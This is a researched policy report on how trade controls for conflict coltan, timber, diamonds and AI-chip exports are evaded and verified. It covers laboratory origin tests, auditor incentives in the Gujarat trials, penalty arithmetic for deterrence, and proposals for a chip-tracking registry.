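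The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) might have set a common standard for tagging schemes, since it used to assess them and recognise those that met its criteria. According to the initiative's *RMI All Minerals Standard Achieves Full LME Recognition*, it was still waiting in December 2023 for ITSCI to respond to its terms. ITSCI paused the process that month, arguing that outside recognition can make companies feel less responsible for their own checks. RMI is now ending its recognition of all such schemes.

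### How Rwanda and the companies responded

Rwanda's mining board did not answer Global Witness's questions. A government spokesperson responded to the UN experts in 2025, saying that Rwanda had a regulated mining sector with proper certification and that the experts had misrepresented the country's security concerns. She did not explain the export figures.

Most of the five exporters did not respond to Global Witness either, though African Panther had earlier denied buying conflict coltan. Traxys, which bought nearly all of African Panther's coltan until March 2025, said it had traced its purchases to specific Rwandan mines and that their mineralogy differed from that of Congolese ore. Traxys stopped buying tantalum from Rwanda in May 2025. The three Chinese smelters denied buying conflict coltan and said their due diligence followed OECD guidance. Ulba, the smelter in Kazakhstan, said it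 had stopped buying from the region in May 2024.

Global Witness connected the coltan to well-known brands mainly through the lists of smelters that companies publish. Amazon, Microsoft, Sony, Toyota, Nvidia and others had listed at least one of the smelters in question. Conflict coltan may therefore have reached their products, but a smelter has many customers, and nobody can tell which of them received metal from Rubaya.

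Several companies replied by pointing to the audits. Samsung said it had no concerns about one of the Chinese smelters, citing the smelter's RMI audit. Ericsson made a similar point but promised to look into the cases. Amazon did not answer Global Witness but later responded to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Conflict coltan from M23-controlled mines laundered through Rwanda's ITSCI scheme*. Microsoft, Honda and LG Display did not respond to the Centre.

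Apple, by contrast, told Global Witness that it had instructed its suppliers to make their smelters stop buying 3T minerals and gold from the DRC and Rwanda, because it feared that industry certification no longer worked. But Apple did not explain how it could be sure of avoiding this ore when smelters mix material from many countries. In 2024 it also stopped listing its smelters in its US disclosure report, so outsiders can no longer check.

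### Should buyers leave Rwanda?

Global Witness wants companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 withdraws from the Rubaya mines, and Amnesty International has called for a similar halt until Rwanda proves that it no longer receives trafficked minerals. ITSCI argues that a blanket boycott would hurt communities that have nothing to do with the war and goes against the OECD's guidance that companies should stay and reduce risks where they can.

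The rise in infant deaths after the 2011 boycott is a strong reason to take this warning seriously. But the OECD guidance also tells companies to drop a supplier immediately if there is a reasonable risk that it is linked to armed groups. If a large share of Rwanda's exports comes from Rubaya and nobody can separate it from the rest, that risk applies to most of the country's exporters.

Global Witness would make an exception for buyers who check the ore's origin and tantalum content themselves before export. Checking the tantalum content is cheap, since exporters usually have the ore analysed anyway. Global Witness saw one laboratory result from Rwanda of over 41% tantalum, well above what is typical of the country's coltan. Checking the origin is harder. Germany developed a laboratory test for this, but an expert told Global Witness that Rwanda has repeatedly refused to use it.

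## Laboratory tests of where timber, minerals and diamonds came from

Laboratories can check some claims about where a good came from without relying on the seller's paperwork. They measure a feature of the good and compare it with reference samples of known origin. Germany's test for ore, which Rwanda has reportedly refused to use, works this way, and so do the tests for timber. For much tropical timber, the reference samples are still being collected.

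### Which wood is it?

The most established test identifies the kind of wood. An expert cuts a clean surface, studies the pattern of cells through a hand lens or microscope, and compares it with reference specimens. This usually reveals the genus but not the species, and it rarely narrows the origin beyond a continent or broad region. The test could have exposed the merpauh that Lumber Liquidators declared as mahogany, because the two woods belong to different genera. It might have missed the Mongolian oak declared as "Welsh oak", since both are in the oak genus.

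Wiedenhoeft, Simeone and colleagues examined the wood anatomy of 73 products from 29 large US retailers (*Fraud and misrepresentation in retail forest products*, 2019). The analysts identified the wood before seeing the sellers' descriptions. Of the 73 products, 45 (62%) were misdescribed. Forty contained a different wood from the one claimed, and 15 were a different type of product, such as a veneer sold as solid wood. Ten had both faults.

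The researchers deliberately bought products sold as containing high-risk woods, so the 62% does not apply to wood products in general. They counted a whole product as misdescribed if even one part was wrong. About a fifth of the species errors could have been honest mistakes. The study could not test claims about origin because the products rarely came with specific ones.

The same researchers sent 55 specimens to five other US laboratories. The best laboratory correctly identified the genus of 76% of them, and the worst, which attempted only ten, identified 6%. The four laboratories other than the worst were right about 80% of the time on the American woods they attempted, but only about half the time on foreign woods, which carry most of the risk. The experts who answered a survey together identified about 830 specimens a year, while the United States imported more than 93 million pieces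 of wooden furniture in 2017.

DNA can help to separate species whose wood looks alike, but it is less reliable for finding where a tree grew. Tracing origin by DNA relies on genetic differences between natural populations, so *Oxygen and Hydrogen Stable Isotope Ratios of Bulk Needles*, a study of Norway spruce, argues that it does not work for plantation trees, which may have been planted with seed from hundreds of kilometres away. Researchers are still developing the method, for example for five North American species in *Harnessing Genomic Information for Identifying the Geographic Origin*.

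### Where did the tree grow?

The leading test of timber's origin uses stable isotopes, which are lighter and heavier forms of the same element. Trees take up hydrogen and oxygen from rainwater in the soil, and the proportions of these forms in rain vary with latitude and distance from the sea. Laboratories can also measure trace elements, such as strontium and zinc, that trees absorb from the soil.

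Mortier, Truszkowski and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods in *A framework for tracing timber following the Ukraine invasion*, using 929 reference samples of birch, beech, pine and oak from Eastern Europe, of which only 24 came from Russia. According to a presentation by World Forest ID (2024), a non-profit that builds reference collections, the UK government commissioned work on a reference database to help find traded timber that was stolen from Ukraine or came from Russia or Belarus.

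From these samples the researchers estimated 20 chemical values, and how much each naturally varies, for points about 25 kilometres apart. To test a claim, they compare a piece of wood with the estimates for each point *x* in the claimed area and add up the mismatches:

S(x) = sum of [(measured value − expected value at x) ÷ expected variation at x]²

If the wood grew at that point, S is unlikely to be very large. The researchers reject the claim only if, at every point in the area, wood that grew there would give a larger S less than 5% of the time.

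A claim about a large area is hard to refute, because the wood only has to match one point in it. For birch, the test rejected 40% of false claims that named a country, 52% of those that named a region, and 60% of those that named a quarter-degree square, which is about 28 kilometres from north to south. For birch from Russia, the share rose from 59% for countries to 82% for squares. The test also wrongly rejected more true claims as they became more precise, with the share rising from 4% to 10%.

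Suppose an inspector tests 100 loads of birch, of which 20 have a false country of origin on their papers. At a detection rate of 40%, the test catches eight of them. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of the other 80, it flags four loads with accurate papers. A third of the 12 rejected loads would then be correctly declared, so a failed test is a reason to investigate an importer but not enough to convict one.

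Real launderers might evade the test more often than the study's figures suggest, because the study chose its false origins at random. The test was weakest when the true and claimed origins were neighbours or lay at similar latitudes, as when Ukrainian birch was declared as Romanian. A launderer who knew this would name a forest just across the border. Even with random claims, the test caught only 47% of misdeclared Belarusian birch.

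The researchers also tried to predict where each sample came from without using any claimed origin. Their predictions were off by 180 to 230 kilometres on average, depending on the genus. For birch, the area that was supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the true location covered about 333,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Finland. Earlier work with trace elements had distinguished logging concessions just 50 kilometres apart, but that task only required choosing from a fixed set of places.

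Tests of DNA, isotopes and trace elements have each failed to trace tropical timber accurately enough, partly because samples from different places are too similar, according to a blog summary of new research on azobé, an African hardwood (Sciency Thoughts, 2025).

### Refuting an origin and proving one

Passing a test is weak evidence of origin, because wood can match more than one place. Birch declared as Lithuanian may match reference samples from Lithuania, but it may match samples from a Belarusian forest across the border just as well. A laboratory can refute a claim mainly with good samples from the declared origin, but to prove one it also needs samples from everywhere else the tree grows, so that it can rule those places out.

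An authority often needs to show only that the claimed origin is false. The EU's deforestation regulation requires the importer to name the plot where the wood grew and vouch for it. If chemical tests rule out that plot, the importer's information is wrong wherever the wood came from. Such precise claims are also the easiest to refute. Sanctions are harder to enforce this way, because showing that birch did not grow in Latvia does not prove that it grew in Russia.

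But chemical testing is little help against a common kind of illegal logging, in which loggers overstate how much ipê grows on a licensed plot and cut the difference from a nearby reserve. The wood is the right species, and both sets of trees grew with the same rain and probably similar soil. The test is much better suited to wood that launderers have moved a long way.

Reference collections need their own chain of custody, since a sample with the wrong coordinates would distort later tests. World Forest ID arranges for its samples to be collected with a fully documented chain of custody, according to RBG Kew, the London botanic garden that analyses and stores them. Kew's collection had 9,214 samples from 39 countries at one count. By May 2024, World Forest ID and its partners had collected 35,000 samples of 378 plant species, including crops such as soy and cocoa. In Mortier and colleagues'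 study, the share of false claims detected at the level of the square rose from 60% to 67% when the claims named sampled regions.

Timber takes more work to test once it has been made into products. Watkinson (2018), of the testing company Agroisolab, asked for a matchbox-sized piece of solid wood, and 10 to 20 grams from each layer of plywood. Each layer may come from a different tree, so a five-layer sheet could need five tests. Separate pieces of a chair or guitar also count as separate samples.

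### Birch products already on sale

World Forest ID used its birch collection to test wood that manufacturers and retailers supplied. For 41% of the samples, the chemistry was inconsistent with the harvest origin in the paperwork, according to Wood and Panel's *Chemical testing gains ground as timber companies strengthen harvest origin verification* (2026). Among products certified by the two main forestry schemes, FSC and PEFC, 46% had the wrong origin or species. Forest Trends, an environmental non-profit, claims in the heading of its summary that 46% of certified samples did not come from the labelled country. That overstates the result if some of them had only the wrong species.

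These samples were not random either. Companies that volunteer may be more careful than others, or they may send in products they already doubt. Still, wrongful rejections are unlikely to explain the 41% figure. If all the paperwork had been correct, a test with error rates like those in Mortier and colleagues' study would have rejected only about 5–10% of the samples.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC, 2025) called the evidence "troubling" but said it could not pursue particular companies because the study kept them anonymous. It had begun running its own isotope tests and comparing sales records. FSC later reported examining the 2023 transactions of 665 certified companies that traded in birch panels. Neither this review nor a related one of birch plywood found evidence that certified companies had bought wood from FSC's former Russian members after FSC withdrew from Russia in April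 2022.

The two findings are compatible. Comparing sales records can uncover a recorded purchase, but Russian birch that arrives through an intermediary with false papers looks like an ordinary purchase. FSC did find that some companies had falsified their traceability documents, and that others had given up their certificates after the review began, possibly to avoid handing over their data. The chemical tests showed that many claimed origins were wrong, but not that the wood was Russian.

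### Matching ore to a mine

The German test for tin, tungsten and tantalum ores can be much more precise than the timber tests. BGR, Germany's geological survey, selects about 50 grains from a sample and uses a laser to measure their chemical composition and estimate the ore's age. It then compares the results with reference samples from the mine named on the papers to judge whether that origin is plausible, as BGR's *Introduction to the Analytical Fingerprint* explains.

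BGR spent three years researching how to confirm the origin of Central African tantalum ores for Germany's development ministry, and called the resulting technique the first of its kind in the world. In a brochure, BGR said the technique could distinguish digging sites only a few hundred metres apart, but this is not an independent assessment because BGR developed the test.

*Data Evaluation for Cassiterite and Coltan Fingerprinting* (Gäbler, Schink and Gawronski, 2020) compares two ways of deciding whether ore samples match. One uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the grains in one sample contain less than a certain amount of an element, but only 35% of the grains in another do, the gap at that point is 0.25. A large distance suggests the samples came from different mines.

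They tried this on seven samples of tin ore from one deposit, comparing each with the other six. They matched all the samples correctly with a wide tolerance, but a narrower one wrongly rejected four of the 42 comparisons, three of them for the same sample. A wide tolerance makes honest miners' ore less likely to be rejected, but it also lets more foreign ore pass. The second method, which takes more account of how the elements vary together, produced fewer false matches. Seven samples from one deposit are too few to show how often smugglers would be caught across Central Africa.

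Mixing can hide small amounts of smuggled ore. Suppose an exporter in Kigali adds one part of coltan from Rubaya to four parts from a Rwandan mine. About ten of the 50 grains the laboratory tests will come from Rubaya, which may be enough to alter the pattern. If only one grain in 50 in the mixture is from Rubaya, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the laboratory's sample will contain none. Smelting removes the chemical signature, so the laboratory has to test the ore before it is smelted.

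A smelter in China could send a sample to BGR's laboratory in Hanover without asking Rwanda, but BGR would still need reference samples from the Rwandan mine named in the ore's papers. The test is also optional. BGR's *Analytical Fingerprint (AFP) for tantalum, tin and tungsten ores* describes it as an additional tool for cases of doubt, so an exporting country can decline to use it when its own ore is under suspicion. *Geofingerprinting and Provenance Determination of Coltan using Handheld Spectroscopic Devices* (Diwakar, Kessinger and Kellar, 2024) explores portable instruments, which could eventually make it easier to check ore at a border.

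### Why diamonds are different

No laboratory can reliably tell where an arbitrary diamond was mined. Diamonds are almost pure carbon, with very low concentrations of trace elements. Those elements reflect conditions deep in the Earth's mantle rather than the place where the stone is found, as James Shigley of the Gemological Institute of America (GIA) explains in Rapaport's *Science Can’t Determine Diamond Origin, Says Top GIA Fellow*. Stones from distant mines may therefore be similar, and stones from the same mine may differ greatly. Laser sampling also leaves a small crater, so it is unsuitable for polished stones, according to JCK's *Where Do Diamonds Come From?*.

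Scientists at Mintek, a South African state research institute, were more optimistic. JCK's *The Origin of Diamonds Can Be Fingerprinted, Study Shows* links their work to the need to separate rebel-held stones from permitted ones in the Central African Republic. Distinguishing a few known areas in one country is easier than identifying the origin of a stone that could have come from anywhere. Rapaport's *The Prospect of Diamond Origin Determination* concludes that no robust study has shown how to do the harder task, and that the only definitive method is to keep a record of origin from the time of mining.

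A laboratory can, however, match a polished diamond to the rough stone it was cut from, if it examined the rough first. National Jeweler's *GIA Now Issuing Country of Origin Reports for Diamonds* (2019) describes how companies send GIA their rough stones in sealed packets with Kimberley Process papers. GIA can later confirm that a polished diamond came from one of those stones. This would expose a workshop in Surat that swapped in a Russian stone during cutting. But GIA takes the country of origin from the papers, so its report will be wrong if the papers are false.

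### How often authorities test

British officials rarely use these methods. The *UKTR report* (2025) from Defra, the UK environment department, lists 109 checks on timber importers in the three years to March 2025, only two of which included scientific testing. Most of the checks were desk-based reviews. The enforcement budget of £650,000 a year had to cover staff and workshops as well as sample analysis. The only seizure, of 26,767 pieces of IKEA furniture, followed a report by the company itself.

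Laboratory tests are also optional under the EU's deforestation regulation. By June 2026, Wood and Panel was reporting that enforcement officials considered scientific evidence more often, though it gave no figures. Companies mostly test the species and trade routes they consider risky.

In the Amazon, environmental agencies use species identification and wood anatomy, which are not always enough to show that a harvest was legal. The first regional map of oxygen isotopes in Amazonian wood appeared only this year, according to Hatton (2026), in *Can Stable Isotopes Help Combat Illegal Logging in the Amazon?*

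## What the trade regimes have in common and where they differ

Authorities seldom test diamonds, timber or ore, so every regime relies on a written record made near the mine or forest. The regimes differ mainly in who makes that record, who pays for it and who faces the consequences if it is false.

| Regime | What the papers claim | Who certifies | Who pays | Who is liable | Independent checks | Where laundering happened |
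|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process | The rough diamonds did not fund rebels | Exporting government | Member governments | Traders, under national law; a member can be suspended | Customs checks, trade statistics, review visits by consent | Export offices |
| G7 and EU ban on Russian diamonds | The stones are not Russian | Importer; also the Antwerp office for larger rough stones entering the EU | Importers | Importer | Inspection of rough stones; spot checks on polished ones | Little proof so far; the cutting workshop is the weakest point |
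| Lacey Act | Species and country of harvest | Importer | Importers | Anyone who trades in illegal wood | None at the forest unless foreign inspectors or campaigners go there | Logging permits, tree counts, repacking abroad |
| EU deforestation regulation | The goods are legal and from land not deforested since 2020 | Importer | Importers | Company that first sells the goods in the EU | Yearly checks on 1–9% of companies | None yet; applies from 30 December 2026 |
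| US conflict minerals rule | What the company learned about origin | Listed company | Listed company | Listed company, for its report but not its purchases | An audit only if it claims "conflict free" | Between the mine and the smelter |
| ITSCI tags and RMI smelter audits | The bag came from a named mine; the smelter investigated its suppliers | Government officials tag; auditors pass smelters | Minerals industry | Companies remain responsible for their purchases | Auditors read smelters' purchase records | Tagging in Rwanda |

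In most of these regimes, liability falls on a company in a rich country, while the laundering happens at the other end of the supply chain. A court in Virginia can fine a flooring retailer that has no firsthand knowledge of the logging, but the logger is beyond its reach. The Kimberley Process avoids this problem by making the exporting government responsible, but that government may profit from the exports.

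### Seven ways the controls failed

The failures in these trades fall into seven types:

- False entry at the source: smugglers obtained Rwandan tags for coltan from Rubaya.
- Overstated legal output: Brazilian loggers exaggerated how much valuable timber grew on licensed plots.
- Mixing: dealers in trading hubs pool diamonds from several countries under a certificate that need not name any of them.
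- Relabelling in a third country: Horizon Plywood had Chinese plywood repacked in Malaysia and Sri Lanka.
- Loss of identity in processing: a Russian diamond polished in Surat counted as Indian under US customs rules.
- A certifier with an interest in passing goods: the Republic of Congo certified about 100 times as many diamonds as it mined.
- A definition that omits the main abuse: the Kimberley Process does not count diamonds from fields where soldiers killed the miners.

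Launderers often combine several of these. Coltan from Rubaya, for example, went through false tagging, mixing and smelting.

Processing also makes the problem harder for researchers to measure. When the Union of Concerned Scientists study examined individual shipments to the United States, it left out furniture and other goods made in third countries because their shipping records contained too little information to estimate the risk. The four direct trades it did examine made up only about 10% of estimated illegal imports before the 2008 amendments.

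### Failures of documents and failures of will

Some of these are failures of documents, in which an authority or buyer would have acted but lacked the right information. Better records can help. A register that added up every load claimed under a logging permit would have exposed the reused permit behind Lumber Liquidators' oak. If smelters pooled their purchase records, an auditor could see that a mine had sold three times its output. When entries are false at the source, someone independent also has to measure what the mine or forest produces, because a better database would still contain the false number.

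Relying on a certifier with a stake in the outcome, or defining the banned goods too narrowly, is a failure of will. The people in charge know about the abuse, or could easily find out, and choose not to act. Kimberley members knew that soldiers had killed miners at Marange. Perfect records of every stone from there would not have kept the diamonds out, because the scheme's definition allows them.

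Trade controls can fail because the documents are inaccurate or because the authorities won't act on accurate ones. One way to tell which problem a regime has is to ask whether the authorities would stop a shipment if everyone knew the truth about it. If they would, the problem is the documents. Peru had the other problem. Its forest inspectorate published accurate findings, which made the conflict worse because powerful people preferred the inaccurate records, and the government dismissed the inspectorate's chief.

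The regimes can respond very differently to the same kind of evidence. In 2004, Kimberley members saw that the Republic of Congo exported far more diamonds than it mined, and they removed the country from the trade. Rwanda's coltan exports also appear to be well above what its mines can produce, but ITSCI has only suspended individual exporters.

The design of a scheme can make honesty more or less risky. IPIS and its co-signatories argue that a state certificate reduces complicated conditions to a yes-or-no verdict on whether minerals can be traded. This makes it riskier to admit a weakness. They prefer due diligence by companies, which allows for gradual improvement, though they concede that its progress has been "uneven and at times disappointing".

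Some bad incentives are commercial rather than political. An auditor who passes everyone may want to be hired again, and a trial in India tested the effect of removing that incentive.

### The Gujarat audit trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state regulator that changed this arrangement.

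The sample was 473 factories in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
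4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The other factories kept the old system. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors therefore probably skipped some of the measurements.

To check these audits, the researchers had engineers repeat readings at a sample of the factories under the old system. The engineers found that 56% of readings were within the legal limits, whereas the auditors had reported about 85%. For soot and other airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors seem to have invented numbers low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

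Under the new system, the share of readings falsely reported as within the limits fell from 29% to around 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the drop.

The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. When it acted on a reading more than ten times the limit, it closed the factory or cut off its power, or threatened to, over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings just above the limit.

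The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers tentatively estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software makes the assignments, so neither officials nor auditors have any choice, and factories pay a fixed price. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that auditors will also need to be paid from pooled fees, because they grow lenient when their income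 depends on satisfied clients.

### Would the same reform work for trade audits?

The conflict of interest also arises in supply chains, but its effect there may be smaller. Short, Toffel and Hugill's *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer paid (5.9 per audit rather than 6.5). They also reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, which supports rotating auditors.

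The study was observational, though it compared audits of the same factory. One large company did all the audits, and buyers nearly always decided which factories it would audit. Unlike factories in Gujarat, these factories therefore had little chance to shop around for a lenient auditor. The study also counted only reported violations, so it doesn't measure how many the auditors missed, regardless of who paid them.

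Carbon offsets are another comparison, because buyers also rely on auditors to check claims they cannot check themselves. In *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) reviewed 95 projects that had substantially overstated their carbon savings. All were registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry, and 21 of its 33 approved auditors had worked on at least one of them. In *Beyond the Headlines*, Verra objects that the review deliberately picked these 95 projects, out of 2,485, because they were known to overstate their credits. The review therefore cannot show how common the problem is, but the number of auditors involved makes it harder to blame a few bad ones.

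The largest obstacle to copying the Gujarat reform is repeating the measurement. An engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but a second auditor at a Chinese smelter would read the same false purchase records as the first and reach the same conclusion, even if both were honest and well paid. The check has to happen where the false number enters the record, which for coltan is the mine. Smelters could pay into a fund that sends randomly assigned geologists to estimate each mine's output, and a second team could repeat a fifth of the surveys.

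Rwanda would have to let these teams in, whereas in Gujarat the regulator backed the experiment and had power over both factories and auditors. Better audits also need penalties behind them. The Gujarat factories reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity, but a US company that reports a link to an armed group has broken no rule. The Kimberley Process doesn't require independent audits of companies, so it would have to introduce them before it could reform how auditors are paid.

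### How large must a penalty be?

Even honest inspectors see only a small share of the goods, so a regime also has to make traders fear being caught. Suppose customs officers inspect 3% of consignments at random and recognise half of the illegal ones they inspect. The chance of catching an illegal consignment is

0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about average profit, will stop if the penalty multiplied by this 1.5% chance is greater than the gain. The penalty must therefore be more than about 67 times the gain. If a container of illegal timber earns €10,000 more than a legal one, a trader who is caught must lose about €667,000, including the value of the seized timber.

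Real penalties are often far smaller. Boise Cascade's fine was twice its gross profit from the illegal plywood. On its own, a fine of that size would deter a risk-neutral buyer only if the chance of being caught were at least 50%. If a cargo is worth five times the extra profit from breaking the law, seizing it deters such a buyer only if the authorities catch at least one illegal cargo in five.

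The EU's deforestation regulation allows heavier fines, but their deterrent effect depends on a company's size because the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover. If the chance of being caught is 1.5%, a 4% fine would deter a company with a turnover of €500 million from breaking the rules for gains of up to €300,000 per consignment. A shell company with a turnover of €1 million would risk only €40,000, enough to deter gains of up to €600. Authorities can also confiscate goods and revenue, but a small importer may have no other assets left by the time it is convicted. Global Plywood had dissolved four years before it pleaded guilty.

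A lower penalty will deter a trader who dislikes risk or fears prison. If each load has an independent 1.5% chance of being caught, a trader who sends 50 illegal loads a year has a 53% chance of losing at least one. The penalty can be much larger if that discovery leads investigators to the others, which is a good reason to make importers keep their records for years.

But the chances of catching each illegal load may not be independent. Inspectors might catch every load with a crudely forged tag and miss all smuggled ore with a genuine one. If the two kinds were equally common, inspectors would still catch half of the illegal loads, but a smuggler with genuine tags would face no risk, so no fine, however large, would deter him.

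### Choosing which loads to inspect

Even if inspectors recognised every illegal load they opened, the penalty would still have to be 33 times the gain. Choosing the right loads to open can reduce the required penalty much more than improving recognition can.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 loads are illegal, and the authorities can inspect 300. Information such as implausible yields or a supplier's record marks 1,000 loads as suspicious, and 300 of those are illegal. The table compares inspecting loads at random with spending 270 of the 300 inspections on suspicious loads.

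| Loads | Illegal loads | Inspections | Chance that an illegal load is caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, chosen at random | 500 | 300 | 1.5% | 67 times the gain |
| 1,000 suspicious loads | 300 | 270 | 13.5% | 7 times the gain |
| 9,000 other loads | 200 | 30 | 0.17% | 600 times the gain |

With the same number of inspections, the authorities would catch about 41 illegal loads instead of seven or eight.

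A second experiment in Gujarat supports targeting. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, more than doubled the number of government inspections at some factories but required the regulator to allocate the extra ones at random. Of the 960 factories in the sample, 481 were assigned extra inspections, according to J-PAL's project summary, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the regulator chose itself. When the regulator chose, the factories it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten inspections a year, while half of all factories received fewer than one.

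Using a model based on these data, the researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information, so better monitoring could have improved the results further. This is consistent with the other Gujarat experiment, where random assignment helped because it stopped factories from choosing their own auditors. Here, random assignment wasted inspections because it stopped the regulator from going where it expected trouble.

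Targeting inspections by risk is less effective if launderers can tell which loads look safe. Suppose the EU deforestation regulation's minimum inspection rates of 1%, 3% and 9% for low-, standard- and high-risk countries applied to consignments, and inspectors recognised half of the illegal consignments they checked. The penalties needed to deter laundering would then be 200, 67 and 22 times the gain. A trader who passed off goods from a high-risk country as coming from a low-risk one would cut the chance of being caught to a ninth.

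Authorities can limit this by keeping some inspections random, so that no category is completely safe from inspection. The random inspections also give an unbiased estimate of how many detectable illegal loads the targeting misses. Letting officials choose which loads to inspect also creates a risk that they will take bribes to skip some.

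## Tracking AI chips from factory to data centre

Unlike trade rules for diamonds, timber and minerals, which depend on a good's origin, US export controls on AI chips depend on the destination. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, so officials have to track each chip after it leaves the factory.

AI chips should be much easier to trace than ore. US companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the AI chips sold abroad, and they know how many they have ordered from the factories. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview*, so recording each one separately adds very little to the price. Chips have serial numbers, and advanced ones also contain a unique cryptographic key that can be used to verify their identity electronically. Both survive installation in a server, whereas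 smelting destroys an ore's chemical signature. Training a leading AI model also takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of power, which are harder to hide than a mining pit in a forest.

Tracking is weakest between the factory and the data centre. Most of the factories are outside the United States, so American officers may never handle the chips. Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users and others through distributors or server builders such as Super Micro and Dell. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) name only a few major distributors, but these supply many small resellers around the world. Their paper, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, is a guide to checks that could start within about a year. It is written for policymakers and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

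### How many chips smugglers took to China

The most prominent recent estimate is that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner cites it as "one estimate", without naming the source, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The interview does mention the research group Epoch AI and the think tank CNAS, which have both modelled the trade.

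Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" for chips diverted up to the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. This unit measures computing power in Nvidia H100 chips. A more powerful chip counts as more than one, so 450,000 chips could be consistent with that median. The median would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which is close to the bottom of Epoch's range. The total depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected. If investigators have found half of the smuggled chips, the total is about 600,000, but if they have found a tenth, it is about three million. Epoch's upper limit implies that they have found a little under a fifth.

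An earlier estimate, in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), was even less certain. It put the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Part of the evidence came from a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. CNAS (2025) calculated that the sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. For example, two sellers might advertise the same stock, or a seller might have none.

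Trade statistics provide a separate check, as they did for Rwandan coltan. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling, but together with the indictments it leaves little doubt that the illicit trade was large.

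### Dummy servers and a drug company

In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, after the real servers had gone, the accused allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The method was apparently not new. In written testimony to a House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen quoted a 2024 press investigation which found that smugglers had copied serial numbers onto other servers when they knew an inspection was coming.

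Other smugglers used a buyer in a third country. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The chips' declared destination was permitted. An exporter could have asked why a drug company needed so many, but Avellar and Grunewald rate checking orders against a customer's line of business as having low effectiveness.

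As well as using paperwork, US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some AI chip shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Chip smugglers take real chips out of a data centre and leave the papers behind, so an inspector looks for a site with fewer chips than its records show. In mineral fraud, an auditor usually looks for a mine that sells more than it could have produced. Coltan smugglers also need clean papers to sell to a smelter that faces audits, whereas the final buyer of smuggled chips in China doesn't need them.

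### A registry and the last recorded holder

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS set up a central registry of serial numbers and owners. The registry would have an advantage over mineral tagging because it could start from a known total. If Nvidia ships 100,000 chips and registered holders can present only 95,000, then 5,000 are missing, and the registry shows who had them last. Nobody independently counts the ore that leaves a small mine in Rwanda, so the mine can overstate its output. Chip resellers couldn't inflate the count this way because they don't make chips and can't add valid serial numbers to the maker's list.

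The registry would be less reliable after the first sale, because it would depend on what each holder reports. Under current law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller intended to divert the chips. They must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately ignore them. Foreign resellers are liable too, but US prosecutors can arrest them only through extradition, and auditors may need a foreign government's help to see their books.

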